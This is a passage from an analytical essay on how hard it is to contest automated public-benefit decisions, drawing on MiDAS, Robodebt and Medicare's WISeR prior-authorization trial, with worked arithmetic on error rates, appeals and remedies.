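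According to Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), British public bodies keep formulas secret because they worry that people will game the system or that disclosure will hurt a supplier's business, and sometimes because they have kept poor records. Courts have not been very sympathetic. In 2008 the Court of Appeal found that the body assessing medicines for the health service acted unfairly when it refused to give a drug company a working copy of its cost model. In 2010 the same court required a London borough to publish and explain the mathematical tool it used to set personal care budgets. In 2018 the High Court called it "untenable" for the Legal Aid Agency to withhold the calculator behind its offer of a lawyer's fee.

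In each of these cases, though, the claimant already knew a formula existed and had the means to go to court. Maxwell and Tomlinson point out that other people rely mainly on freedom of information requests, which are slow and may uncover a problem only after it has affected thousands.

### Experts and deadlines

A claimant who obtains the code needs someone who can read it. A systems analyst told Citron that deciphering Colorado's code would be slow and expensive even if the state published it. Claimants in Michigan had to pay for lawyers, and Carr reports that many used their refunds to cover the fees.

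Citron argues that American courts are unlikely to order the state to pay for such an expert because of the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Under that test, a court weighs what the person could lose and how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of error against the government's interests, including the cost. Suppose a benefit is worth $6,000, an expert costs $40,000, and there is a one-in-fifty chance that the expert finds a fault that changes the result. The expected gain to one claimant is only $120, so the court refuses.

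Citron objects that this counts the whole cost of the expert but only a tiny part of the benefit. Once the expert finds the fault, programmers can remove it from every later case at almost no extra cost. If the software will decide 5,000 similar claims, the expected gain in the example is $600,000. Supporters of automation also rely on how easily software can be corrected, but Citron uses this to argue that claimants should get more help, since a single challenge can improve so many decisions. Her calculation assumes that the agency fixes the fault promptly, which Colorado did not do for its cancer patients.

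Time limits also make decisions harder to challenge. Michigan gave people 30 days to appeal against a fraud finding. The agency's notices didn't mention that it could accept a late appeal for good cause, and many people learned what they owed only after the deadline had passed. Cahoo said she found out months later, when she filed for bankruptcy, although she conceded in her testimony that she might have had some notice. Thirty days is a short time to find a lawyer, and far too short for anyone who first needs the details of an algorithm, which can take a specialist charity two years to get.

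### Reaching someone who can change the result

Colorado's caseworkers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, but a vast number of wrong ones still went through. Citron attributes this partly to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. She expects the officials who hear appeals to have the same bias. A claimant can ask for another hearing officer if the first has a personal or financial connection with the case, but not because the officer trusts computers too much.

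Caseworkers sometimes knew that the computer was wrong but couldn't overrule it. They entered fictitious data until it produced the right result, so a claimant's best hope in those cases was a caseworker willing to do this. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

People outside the benefit system have met similar resistance. A federal database that traces parents who owe child support matched the wrong man to a debt of $206,000. He and his lawyer needed more than two months to persuade a California district attorney's office of the mistake. On social media, where software makes many of the decisions to remove posts, some platforms offered no review. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 users, 230 of whom had appealed. Many of those 230 had trouble because they had no instructions on how to begin or got no reply.

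Narayanan sees the lack of explanation and appeal as a root cause of harm from automated decisions, separate from discrimination. He says this problem gets less attention because unequal treatment provokes people's moral intuitions more readily than poor procedure does. He has also noticed that companies promise full automation when they sell these systems, but when errors appear, they point to fine print that says a human must always make the final decision. That leaves the responsibility with staff the client expected not to need.

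His example of automated fraud accusations without a chance to appeal is the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which brought down the prime minister and his cabinet in January 2021. During the 2010s the tax authority used an automated system to help select parents for fraud checks. Parents could in fact go to court, but they could still lose over a small mistake. The authority read the law as requiring many of them to repay a whole year's allowance for such a mistake, and the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted that reading until October 2019.

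The participants in the *Lawfare* workshop wanted to give appeal officials more discretion than this. If the legal test for a benefit is "medical necessity", for example, they would let a claimant rely on facts that the formula leaves out. Otherwise a hearing may only confirm that the software added up its factors correctly.

### Whether the software was to blame

Many of these failures came from crude rules that people had chosen, such as Michigan's rule that silence meant fraud. According to Lawson, staff could also make the findings themselves, using the same decision trees as the software. The agency estimated that only about 14.8 percent of its findings might have been fully automatic. The plaintiffs counted about 67,000 people with findings that involved MiDAS in some way, so roughly 10,000 of them would have had fully automatic findings. If about 40,000 people were wrongly accused,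 officials must have been involved in at least 30,000 of the mistakes.

That estimate came from the agency, which had reason to prefer a low figure. Federal inspectors reported that in most of the intentional fraud cases they reviewed, MiDAS had made the decision automatically because the claimant hadn't returned the questionnaire. Still, a critic quoted in Metro Times said that many of the "abusive standards" continued after the agency switched off the automatic findings and handed the work back to individuals.

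Human offices hide their reasons too. In 2005 a British court complained about a policy that officials kept "in a departmental drawer". Lyons and colleagues accept that officials and even judges can be biased without anyone seeing it, but reply that institutions have had a long time to develop remedies, such as written criteria, training and panels of several decision-makers. Institutions are still discovering what goes wrong with algorithms. People can also apply a rule as rigidly as any program. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator who couldn't get a plainly racist post removed because no written rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together.

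The Michigan record nevertheless contains evidence that automation made things worse. A contractor, CSG, had recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture", because staff were reluctant to find fraud and thought the penalties too harsh. That reluctance had probably protected some claimants, though nobody seems to have measured how many. The previous computer system had also sent people adequate notices and questions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. MiDAS replaced them with deficient ones, although the agency could have kept the old letters.

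Better design could remove some of these obstacles. The *Lawfare* participants concluded that an automated system might be even easier to challenge than current systems if its builders planned for challenges from the start, and that agencies shouldn't use techniques that make a challenge impossible. Citron and her co-author set a stricter condition in a later article, *The Automated Administrative State*: agencies should adopt such tools only when the tools strengthen people's reasons for accepting an agency's authority.

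### What automation adds

People who deal with benefit offices run entirely by humans also face vague letters, short deadlines and expensive advice. The roofer in the invented case would have faced all three whether an official or an AI agent refused his claim. An institution could fix them without changing its software, and critics who blame them on automation overstate their case.

Trade secrecy can make automated decisions harder to challenge. An agency usually owns its staff manual, and American law requires federal agencies to let the public inspect such manuals, with narrow exceptions. When an agency buys software to apply the rules instead, a private company may own the code and refuse to release it. Claimants may then be unable to look up rules they could once read in the manual.

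Automation also lets institutions cut the staff who answer questions and notice mistakes. Citron reports that Florida cut its Department of Children and Families workforce by 43 percent after it automated public benefits, and that Texas planned to cut 60 percent of its eligibility workers within two years. Someone who gets a confusing letter has fewer people to ask, and the officials who remain may lose the knowledge needed to check the computer's decisions.

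Deference to computers affects claimants as well as officials. Lyons and colleagues warn that people who think of technology as objective may never suspect an error, and so won't contest it. People defer to officials too, but a claimant can at least see that an official is busy or hasn't read the file. Citron thinks agencies can reduce the problem among their own staff by training hearing officers about automation bias and making them explain why they relied on a computer's result, but neither measure would help a claimant who never appeals.

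The largest difference is scale. One official's misreading of a rule affects her own cases, while Michigan's MiDAS system could apply a bad assumption to six years of claims. In principle, scale can also help the people affected, because thousands with the same complaint can share one lawyer and one expert. After a lawsuit, the Michigan agency reviewed its fraud findings, and its examiners overturned every finding based only on a claimant's failure to reply.

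But people affected by the same system can't always challenge it together. In Cahoo's case Lawson refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a MiDAS finding. Some of those people had never seen the questionnaire, others had answered it, and staff had handled steps in some cases that the software handled in others. He thought many of them had legitimate grievances but that a class action was the wrong way to resolve them. By 2023 four plaintiffs remained. The appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the procedures in their own cases broke clearly established law (Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

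## How fewer errors can still leave more of the burden on the people judged

Supporters of automation count how many people an institution wrongly refuses, while critics ask what happens to those people afterwards. An AI system can wrongly refuse fewer people than officials do but leave the people it wrongly refuses worse off. Two imaginary agencies illustrate how these effects combine. Their figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real appeal rates may be quite different.

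### Who is left without a remedy

Suppose 100,000 people who qualify for a benefit apply for it in one year. The number of wrongful refusals left standing after appeals is

N × e × (1 − a × s)

where N is the number of people entitled to the benefit, e is the share of them whom the agency wrongly refuses, a is the share of those refused who appeal, and s is the share of their appeals that succeed. An agency's published overturn rate is a different number from s, because it includes appeals by people who didn't qualify.

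Officials at this agency wrongly refuse 10 percent of entitled applicants. Of those, 30 percent appeal, and 60 percent of the appeals succeed. The agency then switches to an AI system that wrongly refuses only 7 percent. But people find its decisions harder to challenge, so only 10 percent of those it wrongly refuses appeal, and 60 percent of the appeals still succeed.

| | Officials | AI system |
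|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Appeals against them | 3,000 | 700 |
| Successful appeals | 1,800 | 420 |
| Wrongful refusals left standing | 8,200 | 6,580 |
| Share of wronged people who get a remedy | 18% | 6% |

The AI system leaves 1,620 fewer people without a benefit they qualify for, so someone choosing between the two systems before applying would do better to choose the AI. But someone the AI has wrongly refused is worse off than someone an official has wrongly refused, with a third of the chance of getting the decision changed. The agency now pays arrears to 420 people instead of 1,800, a fall of 77 percent, while the number left with the whole loss falls by only 20 percent. The total burden of error has shrunk, but the people wrongly refused bear a larger share of it.

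Appeals fell from 3,000 to 700, but fewer errors account for only 900 of that drop. The other 1,400 are people who would have appealed if the old appeal rate had held. A reader who saw only the totals could easily mistake the whole drop for proof of accuracy.

The AI system has to be more accurate than officials just to leave the same number of people without a remedy. Since 6 percent of the people it wrongs get one, it matches the officials' 8,200 when its error rate e satisfies e × 0.94 = 0.082, which makes e about 8.7 percent. If its error rate is between 8.7 and 10 percent, it makes fewer mistakes than officials but leaves more people without a remedy. At 9 percent, for example, the agency could truthfully announce that it had cut wrongful refusals by a tenth, but 8,460 would remain after appeals.

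That break-even rate depends heavily on how well appeals worked before. Here appeals corrected only 18 of every 100 wrongful refusals, so an AI system with an error rate below 8.2 percent would do better than the officials even if nobody appealed against it. If 80 percent of the people wronged by officials had appealed, with the same success rate, only 5,200 wrongful refusals would have remained. The AI system would then need an error rate below about 5.5 percent, and at 7 percent it would do worse than the officials. Accuracy can outweigh access to appeal, most easily where few people were appealing successfully before.

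The agency could keep the AI system and get appeals back up to 30 percent, which would reduce the number of uncorrected errors from 6,580 to 5,740.

### What accuracy is worth

Economists treat accuracy as worth paying for only when it does enough good. Kaplow applied this approach to legal decisions, including decisions about government benefits that work as insurance, in *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication* (1994) and restated it in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication* (2015). The value of a more accurate system is the good it does by avoiding mistakes, minus the harm from new mistakes in cases the old system got right and the extra cost of running it.

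Comparing error rates hides new mistakes, because the 7,000 people whom the AI system wrongly refuses need not be among the 10,000 whom officials would have wrongly refused. Suppose 4,000 people would be wrongly refused under either system. Then the AI system pays 6,000 people whom officials would have wrongly refused, and wrongly refuses 3,000 whom officials would have paid. Wrongful refusals fall by 3,000 overall, but the 3,000 newly refused people lose a benefit because of the change, and they are less likely to appeal than people refused by officials.

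The formula also leaves out wrongful awards. An agency could nearly eliminate wrongful refusals by approving almost everyone, so an error rate of 7 percent is an improvement only if the agency hasn't achieved it by paying a large number of people who don't qualify.

### A fault that lasts eighteen months

A yearly error rate doesn't show when the errors happen, which matters a great deal if software improves after it goes into use. Suppose a second agency receives claims from 10,000 qualified people a month. Officials would wrongly refuse 8 percent of them, or 800 people. The agency's AI system starts out with an unnoticed fault and wrongly refuses 12 percent, or 1,200. An engineer repairs the fault at the end of month 18, and from then on the system wrongly refuses 3 percent, or 300.

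Leaving appeals aside, the AI system has wrongly refused 21,600 people by the end of month 18, while officials would have wrongly refused 14,400. After the repair, it wrongly refuses 500 fewer people a month than officials would, so its total stays higher until month 33. By the end of five years, it has made 34,200 wrongful refusals, compared with 48,000 for officials. The agency can fairly say that the AI system spared 13,800 people a wrongful refusal.

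But the gain and the loss fall on different people. The AI system made 21,000 fewer wrongful refusals than officials would have among people who applied after the repair, but 7,200 more among those who applied in the first eighteen months. System correction does nothing for these early applicants.

The month in which the AI system draws level is

t × (b − g) ÷ (h − g)

where t is the month of the repair, b and g are the software's error rates before and after it, and h is the officials' error rate. In the example this is 18 × 9 ÷ 5, or 32.4. Every month that the fault goes unnoticed therefore puts off the break-even point by 1.8 months. A repair at the end of month 6 would bring it forward to month 11. Adding the first agency's appeal rates to the sum would push it back from month 33 to month 41, because the people wronged by officials would more often get a remedy.

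All this assumes the software stays repaired, but benefit rules change, and an update can introduce a new fault. After eighteen months at 12 percent, the AI system needs more than fourteen months at 3 percent to come out ahead of officials. If similar faults keep appearing sooner than that after each repair, and each takes as long to find, the system never catches up, even though engineers repair every one.

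### Who pays if the agency reopens the cases

Now suppose that at the end of month 18 the agency also reviews its old refusals and corrects 90 percent of the wrongful ones. That leaves 2,160 wrongful refusals, 85 percent fewer than the officials' 14,400, even though the AI system originally made 50 percent more than the officials did.

That is probably too generous. The software still makes 300 mistakes a month after the repair, so the fault may have caused only 900 of the 1,200 monthly mistakes before it, and a search for that fault would miss the other 300. If the agency corrects 90 percent of the 16,200 refusals the fault caused, 7,020 wrongful refusals remain, which is still less than half the officials' total. The comparison also assumes that the officials made scattered mistakes, which are hard to search for. When officials all follow the same wrong guidance, an agency can reopen their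 decisions too, as the DWP did.

Reopening cases moves the loss from the refused people to the institution, while the engineer's work is the same whether or not the cases are reopened. If the benefit is worth $1,000 a month, then by the end of month 18 the 21,600 people, who have gone without it for nine months on average, have missed about $194 million in total. If the agency reopens the cases and corrects 90 percent of them, it pays out roughly $175 million in arrears and leaves the refused people with $19 million of the loss. If it only repairs the software, it keeps the whole $194 million, apart from whatever people win on appeal.

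Kaplow's reasoning about insurance helps explain why this matters even when the total looks good. He argues that when a payment is meant to compensate people for a loss, accuracy is valuable because money is worth more to someone who has lost more. He measures that value by the *risk premium*, roughly what people would give up in advance to be protected from the risk, and says the analysis also applies to disability claims under social insurance. By the same logic, applicants who didn't know whether they would apply before or after the repair would want the agency to reopen old cases, because each would prefer a small share of a cost spread over all taxpayers to a chance of losing a year's income.

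An agency has the opposite incentive, since it owes the arrears only if it looks at past cases. Finding out whether institutions reopen cases in practice takes evidence as well as arithmetic.

### Unequal harm and concentrated errors

In both examples, every wrongful refusal counts as equally bad. If the AI system's mistakes did 25 percent more harm on average than the officials', its advantage at the first agency would disappear, because 6,580 × 1.25 is slightly more than 8,200. Kaplow, writing about decisions to permit or prohibit something, such as licensing and drug approval, thinks it "better to make many mistakes of little consequence than a few that are momentous". A system that almost never errs on routine claims but regularly misreads the files of very ill people could have a very low error rate and still do more harm than the officials it replaced.

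Waiting also hurts some people more than others. GAO found that women and older people made up a larger share of the Americans who went bankrupt during a disability appeal than of all those who appealed. The Social Security Forum's *Deaths While Waiting for a Disability Decision* (2025) cites the Social Security Administration's own estimate that about 30,000 people died in 2023 while a disability claim was pending at some stage from the first decision to the hearing. Not all of them would have qualified, but reopening a claim comes too late for those who would have.

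The overall error rate can also fall while one group does much worse. Suppose 10,000 of the first agency's 100,000 applicants have irregular earnings, and the AI system wrongly refuses 25 percent of them and 5 percent of everybody else, which still comes to 7 percent overall. Officials would have wrongly refused 1,000 people with irregular earnings, and 820 of those refusals would have stood after appeals. The AI system wrongly refuses 2,500 of them, and 2,350 of those refusals stand. The number of people in this group left without a remedy nearly triples, even though the agency reports a large improvement overall.

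*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) therefore proposes that regulators look at a system's *error profile*, meaning how its errors are spread across groups and between types of mistake. An institution can publish these figures without revealing trade secrets or helping applicants cheat. If the errors fall heavily on one group or run mostly in one direction, the law should require the institution to disclose more about the system unless it can show good reason not to. The proposal covers AI agents as well as older scoring software, but it depends on the agency checking a sample of its refusals.

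Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, respond to the fear that the same people will be shut out everywhere if every employer ranks applicants with the same software. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers share an algorithm or each use their own. This well-known reply doesn't reassure a benefit claimant, because a benefit that the law owes to everyone who qualifies has no fixed number of places, so a wrongful refusal doesn't free a place for anyone else.

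A claimant who is refused can't take the claim to a rival agency and can only apply again. If two officials each wrongly refuse 10 percent of qualified people, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 qualified applicant in 100 would be refused both times. Real officials probably make mistakes on the same difficult files, so the true figure would be higher. But software with an unrepaired fault will tend to refuse the same file every time. Applying again is therefore less likely to help than it would be with human officials, even though the agency may find a fault in a single system more easily.

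### When appeals reveal the fault

Both examples treat the error rate and the appeal rate as separate, which is their most serious weakness. An institution can also learn from appeals where it is going wrong. A refused applicant often knows something that the decision-maker missed, such as how long he can sit in a chair. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals use this knowledge cheaply, since the higher tribunal hears only the cases that people bring to it. He concludes that an appeals process may therefore reduce mistakes more than spending the same money on first decisions. The argument depends on wronged people appealing, and when nine in ten of them don't, most of what they know never reaches the institution.

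An institution can also look for mistakes without waiting for people to come forward. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied whether an employment office can find more of the jobseekers most at risk of long-term unemployment by improving its predictions or by screening more people. In their mathematical model and in German records covering hundreds of thousands of jobseekers, a small increase in screening usually found more of the people at risk than a small improvement in prediction. The exceptions were systems whose predictions explained almost none or almost all of the differences between people. They didn't study appeals, but their finding suggests that a benefit agency with money to spare should consider having staff recheck more refusals before it pays for a slightly better model.

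Suppose the second agency notices its fault only after a certain number of the people it wrongs have appealed. The fault wrongs 900 people a month, so the agency gets 270 of these appeals a month if 30 percent appeal and 90 if 10 percent do. At the lower rate, discovery takes three times as long, so a fault that the agency would have repaired at the end of month 6 lasts until the end of month 18, and the break-even point moves from month 11 to month 33. Making decisions harder to challenge would then cause more wrongful refusals and leave more of them uncorrected.

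Ninety appeals a month may still be enough to reveal a fault if somebody reads them together. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, devised a test that flags a group when its share of complaints is clearly larger than its share of the population. They ran it on American reports of heart inflammation (myocarditis) after COVID-19 vaccination. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version used and how strict they made it. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, so an agency searching for an unknown fault would probably need more reports. Even so, an agency that takes eighteen months to spot a fault producing ninety appeals a month probably isn't checking them for patterns.

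The test has two weaknesses that matter for benefits. When two groups suffer equally, it tends to find the larger one first. It also needs an assumption about how readily each group complains. If an agency wrongly refuses people with poor English at twice the rate of other applicants, but those people are half as likely to appeal as others wrongly refused, they will make up their normal share of appeals against wrongful refusals. The agency could then study every appeal it received without noticing that it wrongly refuses them more often.

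## Whether institutions repair the faults they can find

In both of those examples, the agency repairs its software once somebody notices the fault. Real governments sometimes know about a fault and leave it alone. From 2015 to 2020, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients using a method its own lawyers had warned against. It continued even as a tribunal repeatedly rejected the method.

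### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains how the scheme worked. Kyrou, a judge, was then president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals about benefits. Many Australians who claim a benefit while doing casual work have to report their income every fortnight, because it can affect the payment. The two departments that ran the scheme took the total an employer reported to the tax office for a longer period and assumed that the person had earned the same amount in every fortnight, as Michigan's unemployment agency did with quarterly wage reports.

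Suppose a café employs a student all year. She earns A$1,300 in each of ten fortnights, A$13,000 in total, and claims a benefit in the other sixteen, when she earns nothing. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her wages are A$500 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have earned A$500 in each of the sixteen fortnights for which she truthfully reported zero, and to have hidden A$8,000.

The department then told her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or if it found her explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed that it had overpaid her and that she was to blame, and it added a "recovery fee" of 10 percent. It could take the money from her benefit or her tax refund, or send debt collectors.

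Before 2015, the department also compared benefit and tax records, but a compliance officer picked out the files with the largest differences and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the officers stopped asking. The department gave people a figure and left them to disprove it, which could mean finding payslips from a job they had left years earlier.

In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy put the total at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of it.

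### The appeals the department lost quietly

Anyone with a Robodebt debt could appeal to the tribunal. The first hearing was private, only the recipient attended, and the tribunal did not publish its decision. The losing side could ask for a second hearing, which both sides had to attend, and the tribunal usually published that decision.

Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 first-level decisions that questioned the legal basis for income averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances, so the department lost the point roughly four times in five. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, held that averaging was unlawful because it could not prove that anyone had been overpaid. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it specific legal questions. The department did not attend, and it sent written arguments that skipped two of his questions and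 did not discuss whether averaging was lawful.

The department decided that it had no grounds to challenge Carney's ruling, but it didn't mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, although its duties as a government litigant required it to. It went on averaging because some tribunal members still accepted the method. That justification is weak because the department never asked for a second hearing to settle the disagreement, and it didn't appeal against any of the adverse first-level decisions. According to Kyrou, a May 2018 recommendation advised against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

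A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later concluded that the department could keep raising unlawful debts because nobody published the tribunal decisions and the department didn't tell other applicants or tribunal members about them. It also found that nobody had told the department's most senior official about the decisions, although the law required that official to take relevant ones into account.

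Shavell's argument that appeals inform an institution of its mistakes held up well here, since the department received hundreds of warnings. It could afford to ignore them because, if those 431 debts were of average size, losing every case cost it about A$1.8 million, or roughly a thousandth of what it was claiming. A system correction would have put the whole A$1.76 billion at risk. The tribunal made a case correction for each person who won, while everyone else went on paying.

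### A legal fault that software repeated

Defenders of automation can reply that computers had little to do with this. In-house lawyers advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and the government went ahead without changing it. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, and it was people who kept the tribunal's decisions out of view.

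Most of this reply is right. Robodebt is poor evidence that software is hard to correct, since the department could have stopped averaging whenever it chose. But automation did remove a safeguard. Under the old procedure, an officer who saw a mismatch had a reason to contact the café, which would have explained that the student worked for ten fortnights. Under Robodebt, the mismatch became a debt unless she disproved it. The department designed the process to run with little or no involvement from compliance officers, and it could hardly have pursued 433,000 people if an officer had checked each file.

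The reply also weakens the case for automation. If people decide whether to repair a system, making it easy to repair helps only when they want to repair it. Coglianese and Lai compare the effort of modifying one algorithm with that of retraining many officials, but in Australia effort was never the obstacle.

### Twelve years from debt to compensation

The government ended Robodebt in June 2020 and refunded or cancelled debts, but compensation took longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that a 2021 settlement led to payments of about A$112 million the next year. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, and the government then agreed to pay another A$475 million for the harm it had caused. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to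 A$60 million for administering the settlement.

To get a share, people had to register by March 2026, or by mid-May for late registrations. Those who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but the lawyers don't expect to start paying individually assessed claims until mid-2028. Someone the department pursued in 2016, when it put the scheme online, could therefore wait twelve years. Anyone who missed the notice or had stopped opening letters about Robodebt gets nothing from the new settlement.

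Parliament also replaced the tribunal. The Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, under an act that Kyrou had described while it was still a bill. He picks out five changes meant to stop another Robodebt:

- The tribunal's leaders must look for systemic faults in the decisions that reach them and report them to ministers and agencies.
- A senior panel can take a case that raises a significant issue, and other members must normally have regard to its decision in similar cases.
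- An independent council, which had lost its funding in 2015, can again investigate such faults, and the attorney-general must lay its reports before parliament.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for policy.

Kyrou believes that with these powers the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. He has an obvious interest in thinking well of them, but they do address the specific ways the department avoided a ruling. He concedes that a department could still avoid the senior panel by offering to settle the case. All five powers also depend on someone appealing first, and none, as he describes them, makes an agency reopen old decisions after it loses.

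### Paying companies for the treatment they refuse

Robodebt's managers had a scheme to protect, and in a newer American programme private companies have a direct financial interest in some of their own mistakes. Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, had rarely made doctors get approval before treating a patient, a requirement known as *prior authorization*. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators.

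One company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records, reports that outsiders know little about how the software works or what data it uses. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor may treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

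GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that the contractors that normally review Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. A company in CMS's WISeR model instead receives a share of the spending it prevents, and earns nothing from an approval. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* calculates the payment by taking the average cost of the treatment in the region and applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality.

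CMS answers that the payment rules discourage wrongful refusals. The company loses its fee if the doctor resubmits the request and wins, or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each new review but can earn only one fee per patient for each service. CMS audits decisions and can cut payments or remove a company from the trial. A clinician must also review every refusal before it is issued, though people who check a computer's recommendations often follow them.

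CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, so a correct refusal may protect the patient. The trial excludes emergencies and services that would be dangerous to delay, and CMS wants the software to approve requests automatically wherever possible.

The strength of these safeguards depends partly on the size of the penalty. EFF found in CMS's data guide that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal and refuses 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them wrongly. If doctors get 400 of the wrongful refusals reversed, the company keeps its fees for the other 9,600, or $960,000. If it repaired its software and made no wrongful refusals, it would earn $900,000. A 5 percent penalty would reduce the $960,000 to $912,000, which is still more than the company would earn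 after the repair, but a 10 percent penalty would reduce it to $864,000 and make the repair more profitable.

Those fees and error rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of handling resubmissions and the risk of losing the contract, both of which favour repair. The result also depends heavily on the doctors. If they got more than about 530 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals reversed, even the smaller penalty would be enough to make repair worthwhile.

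### The agency's warning letters

About a month before WISeR launched, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, told CMS that its software would not be fully working or tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. That plan put the burden of unfinished software on Medicare rather than patients, the reverse of Michigan's rule that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud. But it didn't spare patients entirely. According to EFF, Ohio doctors complained in March about long waits, and one wrote that some cases had gone more than six weeks without the tracking number they needed.

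The letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March became public in October, and *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, a Newsweek report by Hanson, describes them. On February 6, CMS told Genzeon, the company for New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, though the limit was three. On February 27, it wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters at all. On February 20, it told Innovaccer that its online portal still wasn't working. The portal had already been a month late when an extension ran out. CMS demanded a plan to correct this and threatened to withhold payment.

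Two of the companies say they acted quickly. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and wrote that it had resolved most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its work had met the programme's deadlines as of February 28, the day after the letter. These are the companies' own accounts, and the status reports EFF obtained show widespread delays in the first few months, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Still, CMS wrote to contractors within five weeks of the programme's start, while the Australian department took no comparable step in four years.

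In the fourth letter, on March 17, CMS told Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters and that its pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following the rules. The records released with the letters include no written reply from Virtix. EFF wrote in September that CMS had made Virtix submit a corrective action plan, but Hanson mentions a demand for such a plan only in the notice to Innovaccer.

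Companies have less incentive to fix one kind of fault than the other, and that difference matters more than the paperwork. Late letters annoyed CMS and could cost a company its payments, so both sides wanted them fixed. But a company that refuses too much earns more unless somebody reverses the refusals, and nobody outside CMS and Virtix can yet tell whether Virtix still refuses too much, if it ever did.

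### How many refusals, and how much harm

The released records contain only partial counts of refusals. In a status report dated March 30, EFF found that two companies had together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, had denied more than it approved. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrongful, although critics have treated such figures as evidence of wrongful refusals. Some of the requests probably failed to meet Medicare's rules, and the programme is meant to catch those. Others may have lacked a document, and a patient whose doctor resubmitted may be counted more than once. The figures cover only two of the six companies, so they can't give a rate for the whole programme.

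In June, Democratic members of Congress asked CMS for more data on its Medicare AI prior authorization pilot (Olsen, 2026). They complained in a letter that CMS had released no comprehensive figures on how the programme was going (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Without figures on resubmissions and appeals, nobody can estimate how many refusals were wrong, and even those figures would leave out patients whose doctors gave up.

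Hanson points out that the warning letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care, or show how individual patients fared. In an April survey, 16 hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The survey came from the state's hospital association, whose members lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, and a senator who opposes the programme published it. More than 18,600 people in the state used the affected services in 2024, according to the Office of Sen. Cantwell.

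*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who gets an injection for back pain every few months at a clinic two and a half hours from home. In February he arrived to learn that he needed approval first. He got the injection about a month later, and the main burden on him was the driving, which came to ten hours in all. He wouldn't appear in any count of denials, because nobody had refused him anything.

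The best evidence so far comes from medical records. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises the first study of WISeR, published in *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country for two years before the launch and six months after it. Relative to the other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by 15 percent and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not decline, so prior authorization itself probably caused the drops.

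We can't tell from the study whether the missing treatment was wasteful or necessary. The fall in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter of the year to 9 percent in the second, when the companies had had time to sort out their backlogs. This improvement came too late for people who needed an injection in February, but it is what one would expect if faulty administration had blocked needed injections early on. Doctors were also learning how to fill in the requests, however, perhaps including requests for treatment of little use, and the researchers think either explanation or both could be right. The fall in the other services shrank much less, from 21 to 18 percent.

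CMS has since eased the rules for some doctors. Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) says that those with an average approval rate of 80 percent or more learned in June that they were exempt from review for a year. This should spare many patients the wait. But the company's own refusals help decide who qualifies, so frequent wrongful refusals could keep a doctor below 80 percent and lead to more reviews.

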